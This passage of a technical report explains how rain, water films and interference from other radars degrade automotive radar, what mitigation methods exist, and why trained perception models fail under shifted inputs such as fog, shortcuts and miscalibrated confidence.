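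Rain affects radar more because raindrops are close in size to radar's wavelength. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives a loss of about 10 decibels per kilometre in rain of 25 mm/h. The signal to and from a car 100 metres away travels 200 metres, so it loses 2 decibels. Since radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, a car about 90 metres away in this rain returns as strong an echo as one 100 metres away in dry air. For snow falling at 10 mm/h (measured as water), which cuts visibility below 100 metres, the survey estimates a loss of about 6 decibels per kilometre, and more if the snow is wet.

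The Cardington measurements broadly agree with these figures. The echo from a target 175 metres away fell by about 0.16 decibels for each extra mm/h of rain, or 3.9 decibels at 25 mm/h, compared with 3.5 decibels using the survey's figure. In the heaviest rain, however, the echo dropped by 20 decibels and the target almost disappeared. The standard formula, in ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), makes the loss proportional to the rain rate raised to the power of about 0.7 at this frequency. Four times as much rain should therefore cause about 2.6 times the loss, or 9 decibels over this path. Smith and colleagues instead calculated the loss from measured drop sizes, but their result was also too low at the peak. They suggest that the extra loss came from hail, which fell with the rain, and from water on the equipment.

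Water on the plastic cover in front of a radar can weaken the signal more than the rain between the car and its target. Arage, Kuehnle and Jakoby (2006), in *Measurement of wet antenna effects on millimetre wave propagation*, report experiments at the supplier Bosch that identified the film of water on the cover as the main cause of poor radar performance in rain and snow. The film absorbs some of the signal and reflects some. Given the properties of water at 77 GHz, an even film a tenth of a millimetre thick should remove roughly 6 decibels on the way out and 6 on the way back, as much as heavy rain along more than a kilometre of path. Separate beads of water probably weaken the signal less than a continuous film. Ehrnsperger (2019) modelled layers of water, snow and ice in front of a radar in a similar way and found that measurements at 24 and 77 GHz agreed with the model. Dry snow absorbs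 less than slush because it contains little liquid water.

Condensation may explain why radar echoes kept getting weaker on a foggy morning at Cardington in March 2022, even though visibility stayed uniformly low for hours. One target's echo remained weak after the fog had cleared. Smith and colleagues attribute the decline to water building up on the targets and the sensor. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data in their synthetic fog unchanged because droplets in the air barely affect radar. They are right about the droplets, but their dataset leaves out the effect of water on the sensor's cover.

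Poor angular resolution limits radar more than weather does. Radar separates objects well by distance. *Advanced Signal Processing and Modeling Techniques for Automotive Radar* (Biswas, Sur and colleagues, 2025) gives the smallest separation it can distinguish as *c*/2*B*, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the range of frequencies in the chirp. For a chirp that covers 1 GHz, this is 15 cm. The smallest angle it can distinguish, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a wavelength of 4 mm and an antenna 10 cm wide, this is about 2°. Matching a lidar's 0.2° would take an antenna more than a metre wide.

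The lidar on the test car in *S2R-Bench* resolved 0.2° in both directions, while one of the car's radars resolved 1.25° horizontally and 2° vertically. At 100 metres, the lidar can separate points about 35 cm apart, but the radar merges objects within an area 2.2 metres wide and 3.5 metres high unless they differ in distance or speed. A pedestrian walking out from behind a parked car may show up separately because he is moving and the car is not. If he stands still beside the car, at the same distance, the radar is likely to receive one echo, mostly from the car. Other vehicles' radars can also cause interference in any weather.

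### Losses that coincide

After the October downpour at Cardington, all three types of sensor took time to recover, probably because their windows and the targets were still wet, although a rain gauge would have shown that the bad weather was over. During the rain, measurements from five instruments across the site still left an uncertainty of up to 20 mm/h in the one-minute rainfall rate. Smith and colleagues conclude that weather measurements alone cannot set exact operating limits, and that a vehicle must also assess how well its own sensors are working.

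The table below combines the measurements and calculations above with the basic physics of each sensor. Losses in the same row can occur together, so one sensor may not be able to cover for another. Radar losses are for the round trip to a target 100 metres away.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Sensors affected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog (visibility 50 m) | 9% of contrast left at 40 m | 0.8% of light returned from 40 m; false points near the car | Under 0.5 dB, more if the cover is wet | Camera and lidar |
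| Heavy rain (25 mm/h) | Lower contrast; drops on the lens | Weaker returns, unpredictable number of points | About 2 dB, more if the cover is wet | All three |
| Heavy snowfall (10 mm/h as water) | Flakes hide objects | False points; blocked and weaker returns | About 1 dB, more if the snow is wet | Mainly camera and lidar |
| Low sun ahead | Saturation and flare | More background light, so shorter range | None | Camera and, to a lesser degree, lidar |
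| Darkness | Photon noise or motion blur | None | None | Camera only |
| Water, slush or mud on the sensors | Local blur or a blocked view | Bent or blocked beams | About 12 dB for an even 0.1 mm film of water | All three, if the same spray reaches them |

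## What interference does to radar

Fog and rain weaken a radar's signal far less than they weaken light, but every other radar nearby adds its own signal. Most new automotive radars share the band from 76 to 81 GHz without any coordination. When another radar's signal enters the receiver, it can produce a detection where no object exists, or raise the background noise enough to hide real objects. The outcome depends mostly on how closely the two radars' chirps match.

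### How an FMCW radar measures distance

A chirp rises in frequency at a steady rate, its slope *S*. An echo from an object at distance *R* comes back after 2*R*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. In that time the transmitted frequency has risen by *S* times the delay, so the echo lags behind it by a fixed amount. The receiver multiplies the two signals together, which produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. This beat frequency *f* gives the distance:

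*R* = *c* · *f* / (2*S*)

At a slope of 10 MHz per microsecond, an echo from 60 metres away returns after 0.4 microseconds and produces a beat of 4 MHz.

Each object produces a tone, and a Fourier transform separates the tones by frequency and so by distance. The radar sends hundreds of chirps in each frame. An object that moves even a fraction of a millimetre between chirps shifts the phase of its tone, and a second Fourier transform, across the chirps, converts these shifts into speed. The output is a grid in which each cell represents one distance and one speed. The radar reports a detection wherever the power in a cell exceeds a threshold, and it compares the signals at its antennas to find the object's angle.

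A radar with this slope might send a 16-microsecond chirp every 20 microseconds, 256 times per frame. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, a General Motors study by Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), simulates long-range radars for which these values are typical. If a filter removes beats above 20 MHz, which correspond to objects more than 300 metres away, it also blocks much of the interference, because another radar's signal gets through only while its frequency is within 20 MHz of the frequency the first radar is transmitting at that moment.

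### Why interference is strong

An echo spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance. Another radar's signal makes only one trip, and its power falls with the square. Buller, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Radar Congestion Study*, a report for NHTSA, give both equations. For two radars with the same power, antenna and wavelength, dividing one equation by the other leaves

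interference / echo = 4π*R*⁴ / (*σRᵢ*²)

where *R* is the distance to the object, *Rᵢ* is the distance to the interfering radar, and *σ* is the object's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strongly it reflects. A car has a cross-section of about 10 m². If the car and the interfering radar are both 100 metres away, the interference is about 12,600 times stronger than the echo, or 41 decibels.

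The ratio of interference to echo changes when the two radars are unequal. Buller and colleagues considered a long-range radar facing forwards and a weaker blind-spot radar facing backwards from the car in front. At 175 metres, the long-range radar receives 25 decibels more interference than echo. At 35 metres, the blind-spot radar receives 52 decibels more, because the stronger transmitter is the one interfering. A deliberate jamming signal also has the advantage of travelling only one way, and an attacker can choose the signal that does the most harm.

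### Ghost targets

If another radar 60 metres away starts a chirp at the same instant as the receiving radar, with the same slope and start frequency, its signal arrives after 0.2 microseconds and produces a 2 MHz beat. The receiving radar calculates distance as if the signal had made a round trip, so it reports an object at 30 metres. *Radar Communication for Combating Mutual Interference of FMCW Radars* (2018) gives a similar example, in which a car at 70 metres appears at its true distance and again as a ghost at 35 metres. At 40 mph, a planner that treated a ghost at 30 metres as a real object would brake as hard as it could.

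If the other chirp starts later, the ghost appears 15 metres farther away for every tenth of a microsecond of delay. Once the signal arrives more than 2 microseconds after the radar's own chirp begins, the beat exceeds 20 MHz and the filter removes it. With a chirp every 20 microseconds and random timing, the signal has a 10% chance of arriving within those 2 microseconds. If both radars also pick their start frequencies at random across 1 GHz, the chance falls to about 2%.

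To be convincing, a ghost also has to persist over several frames, and small differences between the radars' clocks make that difficult. If one clock runs 20 parts per million faster than the other, which is plausible for an ordinary crystal, the timing between the two chirps drifts and the ghost appears to move at 3,000 metres a second. It smears across 15 metres within a frame and is more than 100 metres away by the next. Tracking software usually waits for consistent detections over several frames, so it would probably reject this ghost. For the ghost to pass for a car closing at 15 metres a second, the clocks would have to agree to about one part in ten million.

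Researchers disagree about how often the chirps of different radars match. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues, 2026) argues that manufacturers use a limited number of settings, which makes matches likely and possibly a serious safety risk. *Interference Mitigation for Automotive FMCW Radar Based on Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the probability of equal slopes very low and leaves that case out. *Spatial-Domain Mutual Interference Mitigation for MIMO-FMCW Automotive Radar* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also considers differing signals more common than matching ones. All three papers make these claims in their introductions, without a count from real traffic.

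Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a match. Bazzi and colleagues worry about matching slopes, which two cars with the same model of radar could easily have. A ghost that survives tracking requires the timing to match as well, which should be much rarer. Even without a lasting ghost, matching slopes can do harm, because the other radar's signal can stay inside the filter's band for most of a chirp instead of crossing it quickly.

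Radars also report false objects when no other transmitter is present. Walls, guardrails and lorries reflect a radar's own signal, so some echoes return by a longer route, an effect called multipath. If a car is 40 metres straight ahead and a smooth barrier runs alongside, 5 metres to the right, a signal that bounces off the barrier on the way out and back travels 41.2 metres each way. The radar then places a second car 14° to the right, behind the barrier. This false car moves with the real one, so a tracker is more likely to accept it than a false object caused by interference. Engineers can distinguish multipath from interference by switching off the radar's transmitter while its receiver keeps running, which removes multipath detections but not interference.

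### A rise in the noise floor

When the slopes differ, the other radar's signal sweeps through the filter's band. *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (2025) describes the result as a short chirp whose slope is the difference between the two radars' slopes. If the other radar's slope is 30 MHz per microsecond, its signal passes from 20 MHz below the transmitted frequency to 20 MHz above it in 2 microseconds, an eighth of the chirp. A burst this short contains a wide range of frequencies, so the Fourier transform spreads it over all distances and raises the noise floor, the background level in every cell.

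Processing makes up for much of the interference's one-way advantage. The echo lasts for the whole chirp and repeats in step through all 256 chirps, so its energy collects in one cell, while the bursts scatter over the entire grid. With 640 samples per chirp and one burst in each, processing strengthens the echo relative to the interference by about 61 decibels. The car at 100 metres goes from 41 decibels below the interference to 20 above it. A pedestrian who reflects a tenth as much is 10 decibels above it, roughly what Buller and colleagues say a radar needs to detect an object 90% of the time. With ten such interfering radars, the car would be only 10 decibels above the interference and the pedestrian level with it.

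*Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) likewise warns that this kind of interference can hide pedestrians and cyclists. It adds that the interference can impair detection more than an equal amount of ordinary receiver noise, because the interference is not perfectly even across the spectrum.

Interference adds to the noise in a radar receiver, and detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the signal-to-noise ratio. If interference is ten times as strong as the receiver's own noise (10 decibels), the total noise is 11 times the original and the range falls to 11^(−1/4), or 55%, of its normal value. A radar that normally detects a pedestrian at 100 metres would detect him at 55, just short of the 58 metres needed to stop from 40 mph on a wet road.

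### What reaches the trained model

Whether extra noise leads to missed objects or false ones depends on how the radar sets its detection threshold. Longman and colleagues put two radars in a chamber with walls that absorb radio waves and switched on interfering radars. The radar with a fixed threshold produced many false detections, some in a line straight ahead and others along a curve. The other set its threshold from the average level of the surrounding cells, a method called CFAR (constant false alarm rate). Its threshold rose with the noise, so it avoided a similar burst of false detections but lost some of its weaker detections.

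Longman and colleagues consider the CFAR radar's performance superior. The choice is less obvious for a system that has to recognise its own failures, because missing detections give no warning, while a sudden crowd of false ones at least shows that something is wrong. MOSARIM, a European research project on radar interference, ranked CFAR first among its remedies in 2012. Buller and colleagues removed it from their own list for automated vehicles because it works by making the radar less sensitive.

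Neither the chamber tests nor the congestion simulations measured how the error affects a trained perception model, but the likely effect can be inferred. A model trained on clean radar data learns that a car at 80 metres normally returns a few points and that an empty patch of road returns none. Under interference, the car may return none as well. The model could allow for this if it received the noise level along with the points. But many radars, including two of the three that Longman and colleagues tested, pass on only their detections, so the model lacks the information that would explain the missing points.

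Camera and lidar might protect a fusion model from radar interference, depending on how the model learned to weigh its sensors. If it learned to rely on radar in fog, interference in fog would leave it with little usable data. A model that usually gives heavy weight to strong radar returns could also accept a ghost that the camera doesn't support. Lowering radar's overall weight would reduce this risk but would also give up radar's main advantage in bad weather. Engineers can test both cases before deployment by adding simulated interference to the raw radar signal and running the whole processing chain, including the detection threshold. Deleting random points from the finished list would be easier but less realistic, because interference removes weak and distant objects first.

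### How bad congestion could get

Bosch coordinated MOSARIM, which began in 2010. Kunert, Bodereau and colleagues (2010) reviewed the remedies then available, and later work packages tested actual radars. The partners withheld some of their sensor data for commercial reasons. They judged the effects mainly in broad classes, such as "below 2 decibels" or "above 10", and kept even those results confidential.

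In a simulation, Buller and colleagues calculated the interference from traffic with cars an average of 15 metres apart, added it as noise to a generic radar model, and recorded the distance at which the radar began to track a car continuously until impact. The table gives that distance as a share of the distance without interference.

| Situation | Radars in 76–77 GHz | Radars spread over 76–81 GHz |
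|---|---|---|
| Oncoming traffic, long-range radars | 11% | 16% |
| Oncoming traffic, mid-range radars | 33% | 44% |
| Overtaking traffic, mid-range radars | 88% | 94% |
| Reversing out of a parking space towards long-range radars | 25% | 41% |

Oncoming traffic causes much more interference than overtaking traffic because the radars point straight at each other. Spreading the radars over five times as much spectrum helps surprisingly little. The model probably overstates the loss for a modern radar because it doesn't include any methods designed to reduce interference. But it also treats all interference as noise, so it leaves out ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there.

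The best recent measurements come from Longman and colleagues. Outdoors, they placed 15 small radars 5 to 15 metres from a test radar to stand in for long-range radars at 55 to 165 metres. The noise floor rose by 6.5 decibels, within 1.5 decibels of their simulation. They used the fourth-root rule to calculate, rather than measure, the resulting 31% loss of range. They observed the loss directly in a second radar, using 30 interfering radars. A target at 180 metres began to fade when seven were on and had disappeared once twelve were on. The maximum range eventually fell from 200 metres to 80.

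A drop in range from 200 metres to 80 corresponds to a loss of 16 decibels under the fourth-root rule, but the same radar lost only about 4 decibels in the chamber with 30 interferers. The waveforms may explain the difference. Ten of the outdoor radars used chirps similar to the test radar's, and its signal-to-noise ratio fell most sharply when those ten were turned on. A test with only one type of interfering radar could therefore be far too lenient or far too harsh.

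Longman and colleagues also simulated a six-lane highway with walls. With few vehicles on the road, the probability of detection stayed above 95%. In the worst cases, with most vehicles carrying several radars, it fell below 20%. Interference was worse with 143 vehicles than with 334, because vehicles in the denser traffic blocked each other's signals. Only 23 of them had a clear line to the test car, compared with 33 in the lighter traffic.

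This makes 20 radars within 100 metres a poor limit for the invented taxi service, because three oncoming radars with similar chirps could cause harm even when twenty behind lorries may not. A limit on the rise in the radar's own noise floor would reflect the interference more closely, if the supplier provides that figure.

The studies from 2026 still describe present levels of interference as manageable. A manager at the chipmaker NXP told a conference in 2016 that interference was not yet a problem but would become one, and that forecast may yet prove right, since more cars now carry several radars each. Testing was still limited when Buller and colleagues interviewed nine carmakers and suppliers in early 2017. Suppliers mostly tested one radar against another, and carmakers relied on the suppliers. Buller and colleagues suggest testing against two kinds of transmitter, one that copies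 the radar's own waveform and one that emits plain noise, which would cover both mechanisms without testing every combination of products.

### Remedies and how they fail

The simplest remedy is blanking, which means finding the burst in the recorded samples and setting those samples to zero. Buller and colleagues estimate that repairs of this kind reduce interference by 3 to 20 decibels. Blanking also deletes the part of the echo that arrived during the burst. One burst that covers an eighth of the chirp reduces sensitivity by only about 0.6 decibels, but ten at random times would leave roughly a quarter of the samples, reducing sensitivity by nearly 6 decibels and detection range by 28%. The gaps also create false peaks around strong echoes, which can hide a weaker object nearby.

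Blanking works worst against similar chirps. If the slopes differ by 2 MHz per microsecond instead of 20, the interfering signal takes 20 microseconds to cross the band. That is longer than the whole chirp, so blanking it would leave nothing. A perfectly matching chirp produces a steady tone like an echo's, so the radar has no burst to detect.

Radars can avoid matching by varying their chirps. The baseline radar in these studies keeps the same start frequency. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) treats this baseline as representative of radars now on sale. If two such radars interfere, they may keep interfering until the cars move apart. If each radar picks a new start frequency for every chirp, interference spoils a few chirps rather than a whole frame. Bazzi and colleagues found this the most effective of the methods they simulated,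 but only when there was enough spectrum to spread the chirps across. Chips that can change frequency this freely are also hard to build.

*CFAR-Based Interference Mitigation for FMCW Automotive Radar Systems* (2021) points out that random chirps prevent ghosts but remove only part of the interference, and the rest becomes noise. Changing the slope or bandwidth as well would make matches even rarer, but the radar's resolution and maximum range would then vary from chirp to chirp. In the simulation by Longman and colleagues, random delays between chirps made almost no difference because the radars' settings already varied.

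Miccoli and colleagues simulated two schemes in which radars change frequency less often. In the first, a radar listens during the pause between frames and changes frequency if it receives too much power. In the second, it changes only after interference has spoiled some of its own chirps. The simulated highway had 150 vehicles per kilometre, all using identical waveforms at 140 GHz, a band the industry is considering for future radars. The first scheme was more robust when the radars had plenty of spectrum, but the second worked better when they had little. One likely reason is that a listening radar in a narrow band nearly always picks up other signals, so it keeps changing frequency, sometimes from a usable one to a worse one.

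In this study, a frame counts as lost if interference spoils at least 20% of its chirps, and the system fails after three lost frames in a row. Three frames last 77 milliseconds on the front radar and 240 milliseconds on the corner radars. A car at 40 mph travels 1.4 metres in the first interval and 4.3 metres in the second. Whether such a gap is dangerous depends on what else the car can detect in the meantime.

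A radar with several antennas can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of the interference. Buller and colleagues estimate a gain of 5 to 10 decibels for current designs. This doesn't help when the interfering radar is mounted on the car that is most important to detect, since suppressing that direction also suppresses the car's echo. The number of antennas also limits how many directions a radar can suppress at once, and reflections bring the same interference in from several sides. Jin and colleagues try to separate signals more finely by also using the pattern in which a radar's antennas transmit in turn or vary their phase. An interfering radar uses a different, unknown pattern, so the receiving radar has to estimate its effect.

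Polarisation can also separate signals. If every front radar transmits waves tilted at 45°, the waves from an oncoming car are polarised at right angles to the ones the receiver accepts, which can reduce interference by up to 15 decibels. Bazzi and colleagues doubt that it would do so in practice, because radars sit behind bumpers, which rotate the polarisation, and signals from the side aren't polarised at right angles.

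In simulations, coordination between radars performs best. Longman and colleagues found that radars kept a high probability of detection, even when most vehicles had radar, if they synchronised their clocks, for instance by satellite navigation, and took separate slots of time and frequency. *RadChat* (2019) proposes that cars arrange this among themselves by radio. Such a scheme needs extra equipment and a common standard, and it cannot control older cars that don't take part. Bazzi and colleagues expect no agreement for several years.

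Simple rules would be easier to adopt. According to Buller and colleagues, giving forward- and rear-facing radars separate parts of the band could reduce interference between them by 60 to 80 decibels. Each group would have less spectrum, however, and the front radars of oncoming cars would still interfere with each other. In ECC Report 262, Europe's Electronic Communications Committee suggests that fixed roadside radars leave cars free of their signals for at least 240 of every 250 milliseconds. Engineers approving a system now can count only on rules already in force.

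With learned denoising, a radar can remove interference without coordinating with other radars. Wang and colleagues convert each received chirp into a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. An echo has a constant beat frequency, so it appears as a level line, while interference appears as a steep one. A neural network removes the steep lines, and software turns the cleaned picture back into a signal. Each of the network's filters samples widely spaced points, which lets the network follow long lines without becoming larger. During training, a contrastive loss rewards output that resembles the clean signal and penalises output that resembles the interference, which the researchers generate from a formula. They report better detection than with ordinary filters, both in simulations and on measured data.

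The formula covers only chirps whose slopes differ from the radar's own. As the slopes get closer, the interference line flattens until it looks like an echo, and the network has no sound basis for removing it. A radar that transmits phase codes instead of chirps would leave a pattern with no line. If the network wasn't trained on a type of interference, it might leave it in place or, worse, remove a faint echo and return a picture that looks clean. Because the network is itself exposed to distribution shift, engineers should test it on types of interfering radar left out of its training. They should also count the real objects it deletes, since a lower noise level alone doesn't show that the objects are still there.

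### Imaging radar on aircraft and satellites

Synthetic aperture radars on aircraft and satellites make pictures of the ground by combining echoes recorded along the flight path. For a satellite 700 kilometres from an object with a cross-section of 10 m², the same formula gives a one-way advantage of 118 decibels. The signal from a ground transmitter with a billionth of the satellite's effective power in that direction would still arrive 28 decibels stronger than the object's echo, before any processing. ITU (2006) issued a recommendation on suppressing such interference in satellite radars operating at 1215 to 1300 MHz.

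Image processing sharpens only signals that match the radar's own pulses, so a ground transmitter's signal smears into a bright streak or a haze across the picture. A classifier trained on clean images could mistake a streak for a road or the edge of a field, or miss what lies beneath it. Flood maps are especially vulnerable because smooth water reflects the pulse away from the satellite and looks dark. If a streak brightens the water, the classifier may label a flooded district as dry land. Filtering out the transmitter's frequencies removes much of the streak, but it also discards the echoes at those frequencies and can leave a blurred image that is just as unfamiliar to the classifier. Comparing the result with an image from another pass over the same area helps distinguish roads from streaks, because a streak will often have moved or gone.

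## Why a trained model can fail when its input changes

Fog, dirt and interference remove information before it reaches the perception model, but a model can also fail when its input still contains everything it needs. BEVerse failed this way on the darkened nuScenes images, while PolarFormer performed far better on the same images. The difference came from how the two models were built and what they had learned.

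Most of the experiments that explain such differences date from 2018 to 2020. They mainly used image classifiers, which identify what is in a picture but not where it is. These networks were much smaller than the largest vision models of 2026, so their scores are out of date, but several of the weaknesses the experiments exposed persist.

### Shortcuts

Training strengthens a model's reliance on any feature that correlates with the right label, even if the feature isn't part of the object. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was a good predictor in the training pictures, but it would be missing in a clinic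 where the classifier examined the skin before the doctor did.

Texture can also be a shortcut. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. (Many answers matched neither and don't count towards these figures.)

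The networks could rely on texture because ImageNet rarely requires anything else. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches 9 pixels square still included the right label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, and it performed better than the original under noise, contrast changes and most other distortions.

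This doesn't prove that attention to shape made the network robust. Blur was the one distortion that hurt the retrained network more than the original, even though it removes fine texture and leaves the outline, which a network that relies on shape should handle well. The fine detail in the paintings may be responsible. The object detection results also don't fit the theory well. A detector built on the network trained only on repainted images scored 70.6, almost the same as the ordinary version's 70.7, while training on both ordinary and repainted images raised the score to 74.0. Variety in the training images may therefore matter as much as shape.

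A medical model can use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut. In an invented example, 30% of the chest X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia but only 1% of those from hospital B, and the training set contains equal numbers from each. A model that recognises only the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the picture, will rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 78% of the time, counting ties as half. At a third hospital it would do no better than chance (50%).

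Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested for this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied their training data. The networks could also identify the source hospital almost perfectly. When the researchers selected X-rays so that pneumonia was ten times as common in those from one training hospital as in those from the other, scores rose on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but the improvement did not carry over to the third.

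### Camera traps at new sites

Camera traps photograph wildlife when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in place, so its background hardly changes, and researchers can easily separate the effect of a new setting from that of a new kind of animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19.1% of pictures from familiar sites and 41.0% of those from new ones.

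When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, the gap in error rates between familiar and new sites halved, from 22 percentage points to about 11. The classifier still had an error rate of 19.6% at new sites, compared with 8.1% at familiar ones. A crop retains some background, and sites also differ in lighting, camera type, and the distance and angle from which the camera photographs the animals. Training on all of the cropped pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

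The ability to detect animals transferred to new sites better than the ability to identify them. A detector's average precision fell only from about 77 at familiar sites to about 71 at new ones. The gap nearly closed when Beery and colleagues kept the most confident detection from each burst of up to five pictures. In a new city, a car's vision system may likewise be better at detecting an object in the road than at identifying it, although traffic is a very different setting.

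Classifiers have more trouble in a new part of the world than at a new site nearby. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region, partly because the backgrounds are different and partly because the classifier has never seen some of the species. Even a classifier that used no shortcuts could not identify those species, because it has no labels for them.

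### Choices that training leaves open

A training set may contain nothing that distinguishes a shortcut from a sound feature. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it produces may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

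A model with two weights shows how this happens. It estimates a quantity as *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂, and in the training data both features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, always equal the right answer. Any two weights that add up to 1 are therefore perfect. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the features are identical, so the difference between the weights never changes:

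| | Starting weights | Trained weights | Held-out error | Output if fog reduces *f*₂ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 70% of the right value |
| Seed 2 | −0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 20% of the right value |

If the starting weights are random with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, models trained from different seeds all get a perfect test score, but their output in fog averages 50% of the right value, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

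D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained copies of each system that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then compared them on stress tests, which use data chosen to probe a particular weakness. In all four fields, copies with equivalent held-out scores performed differently on these tests. The image classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied many times as much between copies on some kinds of degraded photograph.

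If the training data favour a shortcut, the copies should instead fail alike. Using the ink around skin lesions improves the score, so every copy is likely to learn to use it. Small cars in Karlsruhe probably had a similar effect on the lidar detector that Wang and colleagues tested in the United States, since any copy trained on them would learn to draw short boxes. An engineer can check which pattern applies by training perhaps five copies and testing them in fog. If all of them lose about 40 points, a new seed is unlikely to help, and the training data or sensors have to change. If the losses range from 10 points to 60, at least one copy handles fog better, and the engineer can select it on one set of foggy images and confirm the choice on another.

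*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by the number of distinct models that can be trained to solve the same task. The larger the number, the less reason there is to trust any one of them. A stress-test result therefore applies only to the weights that produced it. If a supplier retrains the model with the same data and settings but a new random seed, its held-out score may stay the same while its performance in fog changes.

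### Settings fitted to clean images

Many convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image to find features, rescale each feature before passing it on. The most common method is batch normalisation:

normalised feature = (feature − mean) / standard deviation

During training, the network computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of examples. Afterwards, it uses stored averages for every new image, and if the training images were clean, those averages describe clean images.

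Suppose one feature measures edge strength, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clean images. (These figures are also invented, and real networks add another learned adjustment.) A pedestrian's outline has a strength of 18, which normalises to 2. At a visibility of 200 metres, fog leaves 42% of the contrast of a pedestrian 58 metres away, so the strength drops to 7.6 and the normalised value to −0.6. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so later layers receive nothing from this feature, although nearly half the contrast reached the camera.

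If fog weakened every edge equally, the engineer could correct for it by recomputing the mean and standard deviation on foggy images. They would be 4.2 and 1.7, and the pedestrian's value would return to 2. Recomputing these statistics often recovers part of the accuracy that networks lose on corrupted images, which supports the explanation. But fog leaves 74% of the contrast at 20 metres and 42% at 58 metres, so no single pair of values suits both distances. The car also has to collect foggy frames before it can recompute anything, and an empty road gives different statistics from a busy street in the same fog.

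Weak evidence suggests that changing the type of normalisation isn't enough to prevent failures in fog. Transformers, a newer type of network, mostly normalise with statistics from the current image and store none, so they should hold up well in fog if stored statistics are the main problem. But BEVerse, which processes its images with a transformer, lost far more performance in simulated fog than PolarFormer, which uses a convolutional network. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in many other ways.

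The filters can also be wrong for degraded images. The simplest edge filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. At the border between a wall that sends 100 photons to a pixel and a coat that sends 90, the filter gives 10 on average, but photon noise makes this vary by about 14. The filter therefore responds almost as strongly to plain wall as to the edge of the coat. A filter that averaged 16 pixels on each side would reduce the noise to about 3.5 and reveal the edge. Training on clean daytime pictures does little to favour such a filter, because the two-pixel filter works well on them and locates edges more precisely.

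### Confidence under shift

A classifier usually calculates confidence with the softmax function, which turns the network's scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, the confidence in the leading one is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*)), where *m* is how far its score exceeds the other's. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Softmax compares only the classes it is given, so an object that belongs to neither can still produce a large lead. Training tends to widen the leads, because the training error keeps shrinking as the lead grows, even after the answer is right.

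Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. A constant of 2 would turn a lead of 4 into a confidence of 88%, which is right if such answers are correct 88% of the time. If the setting changes and only 25% of them are correct, the formula still gives 88%, because it doesn't depend on accuracy in the new setting.

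Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared methods for estimating classifiers' uncertainty on increasingly shifted data. Calibration generally got worse along with accuracy, even after corrections fitted to familiar data. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better. Underspecification is a likely reason, since the networks can disagree about a strange image, which lowers their average confidence. If all the networks rely on the same shortcut, their averaged prediction will still be wrong with high confidence.

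Confidence often falls under shift, but too little to separate wrong answers from right ones. In one example from Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-50 labelled a patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence and gave the same label to a cat with elephant skin at 63.9%. It labelled a normal photograph of the cat correctly at 71.1%. A confidence threshold low enough to accept the correct answer comfortably would probably also have accepted the wrong one. In the camera-trap study, the classifier mistook one bobcat for a domestic cat with an average confidence of 0.82 and another for a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

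Detectors also score whether a region contains any object, so weakened features can push a real pedestrian's score below the threshold. The planner then receives neither a box for the pedestrian nor a low confidence score that could warn of a possible miss.

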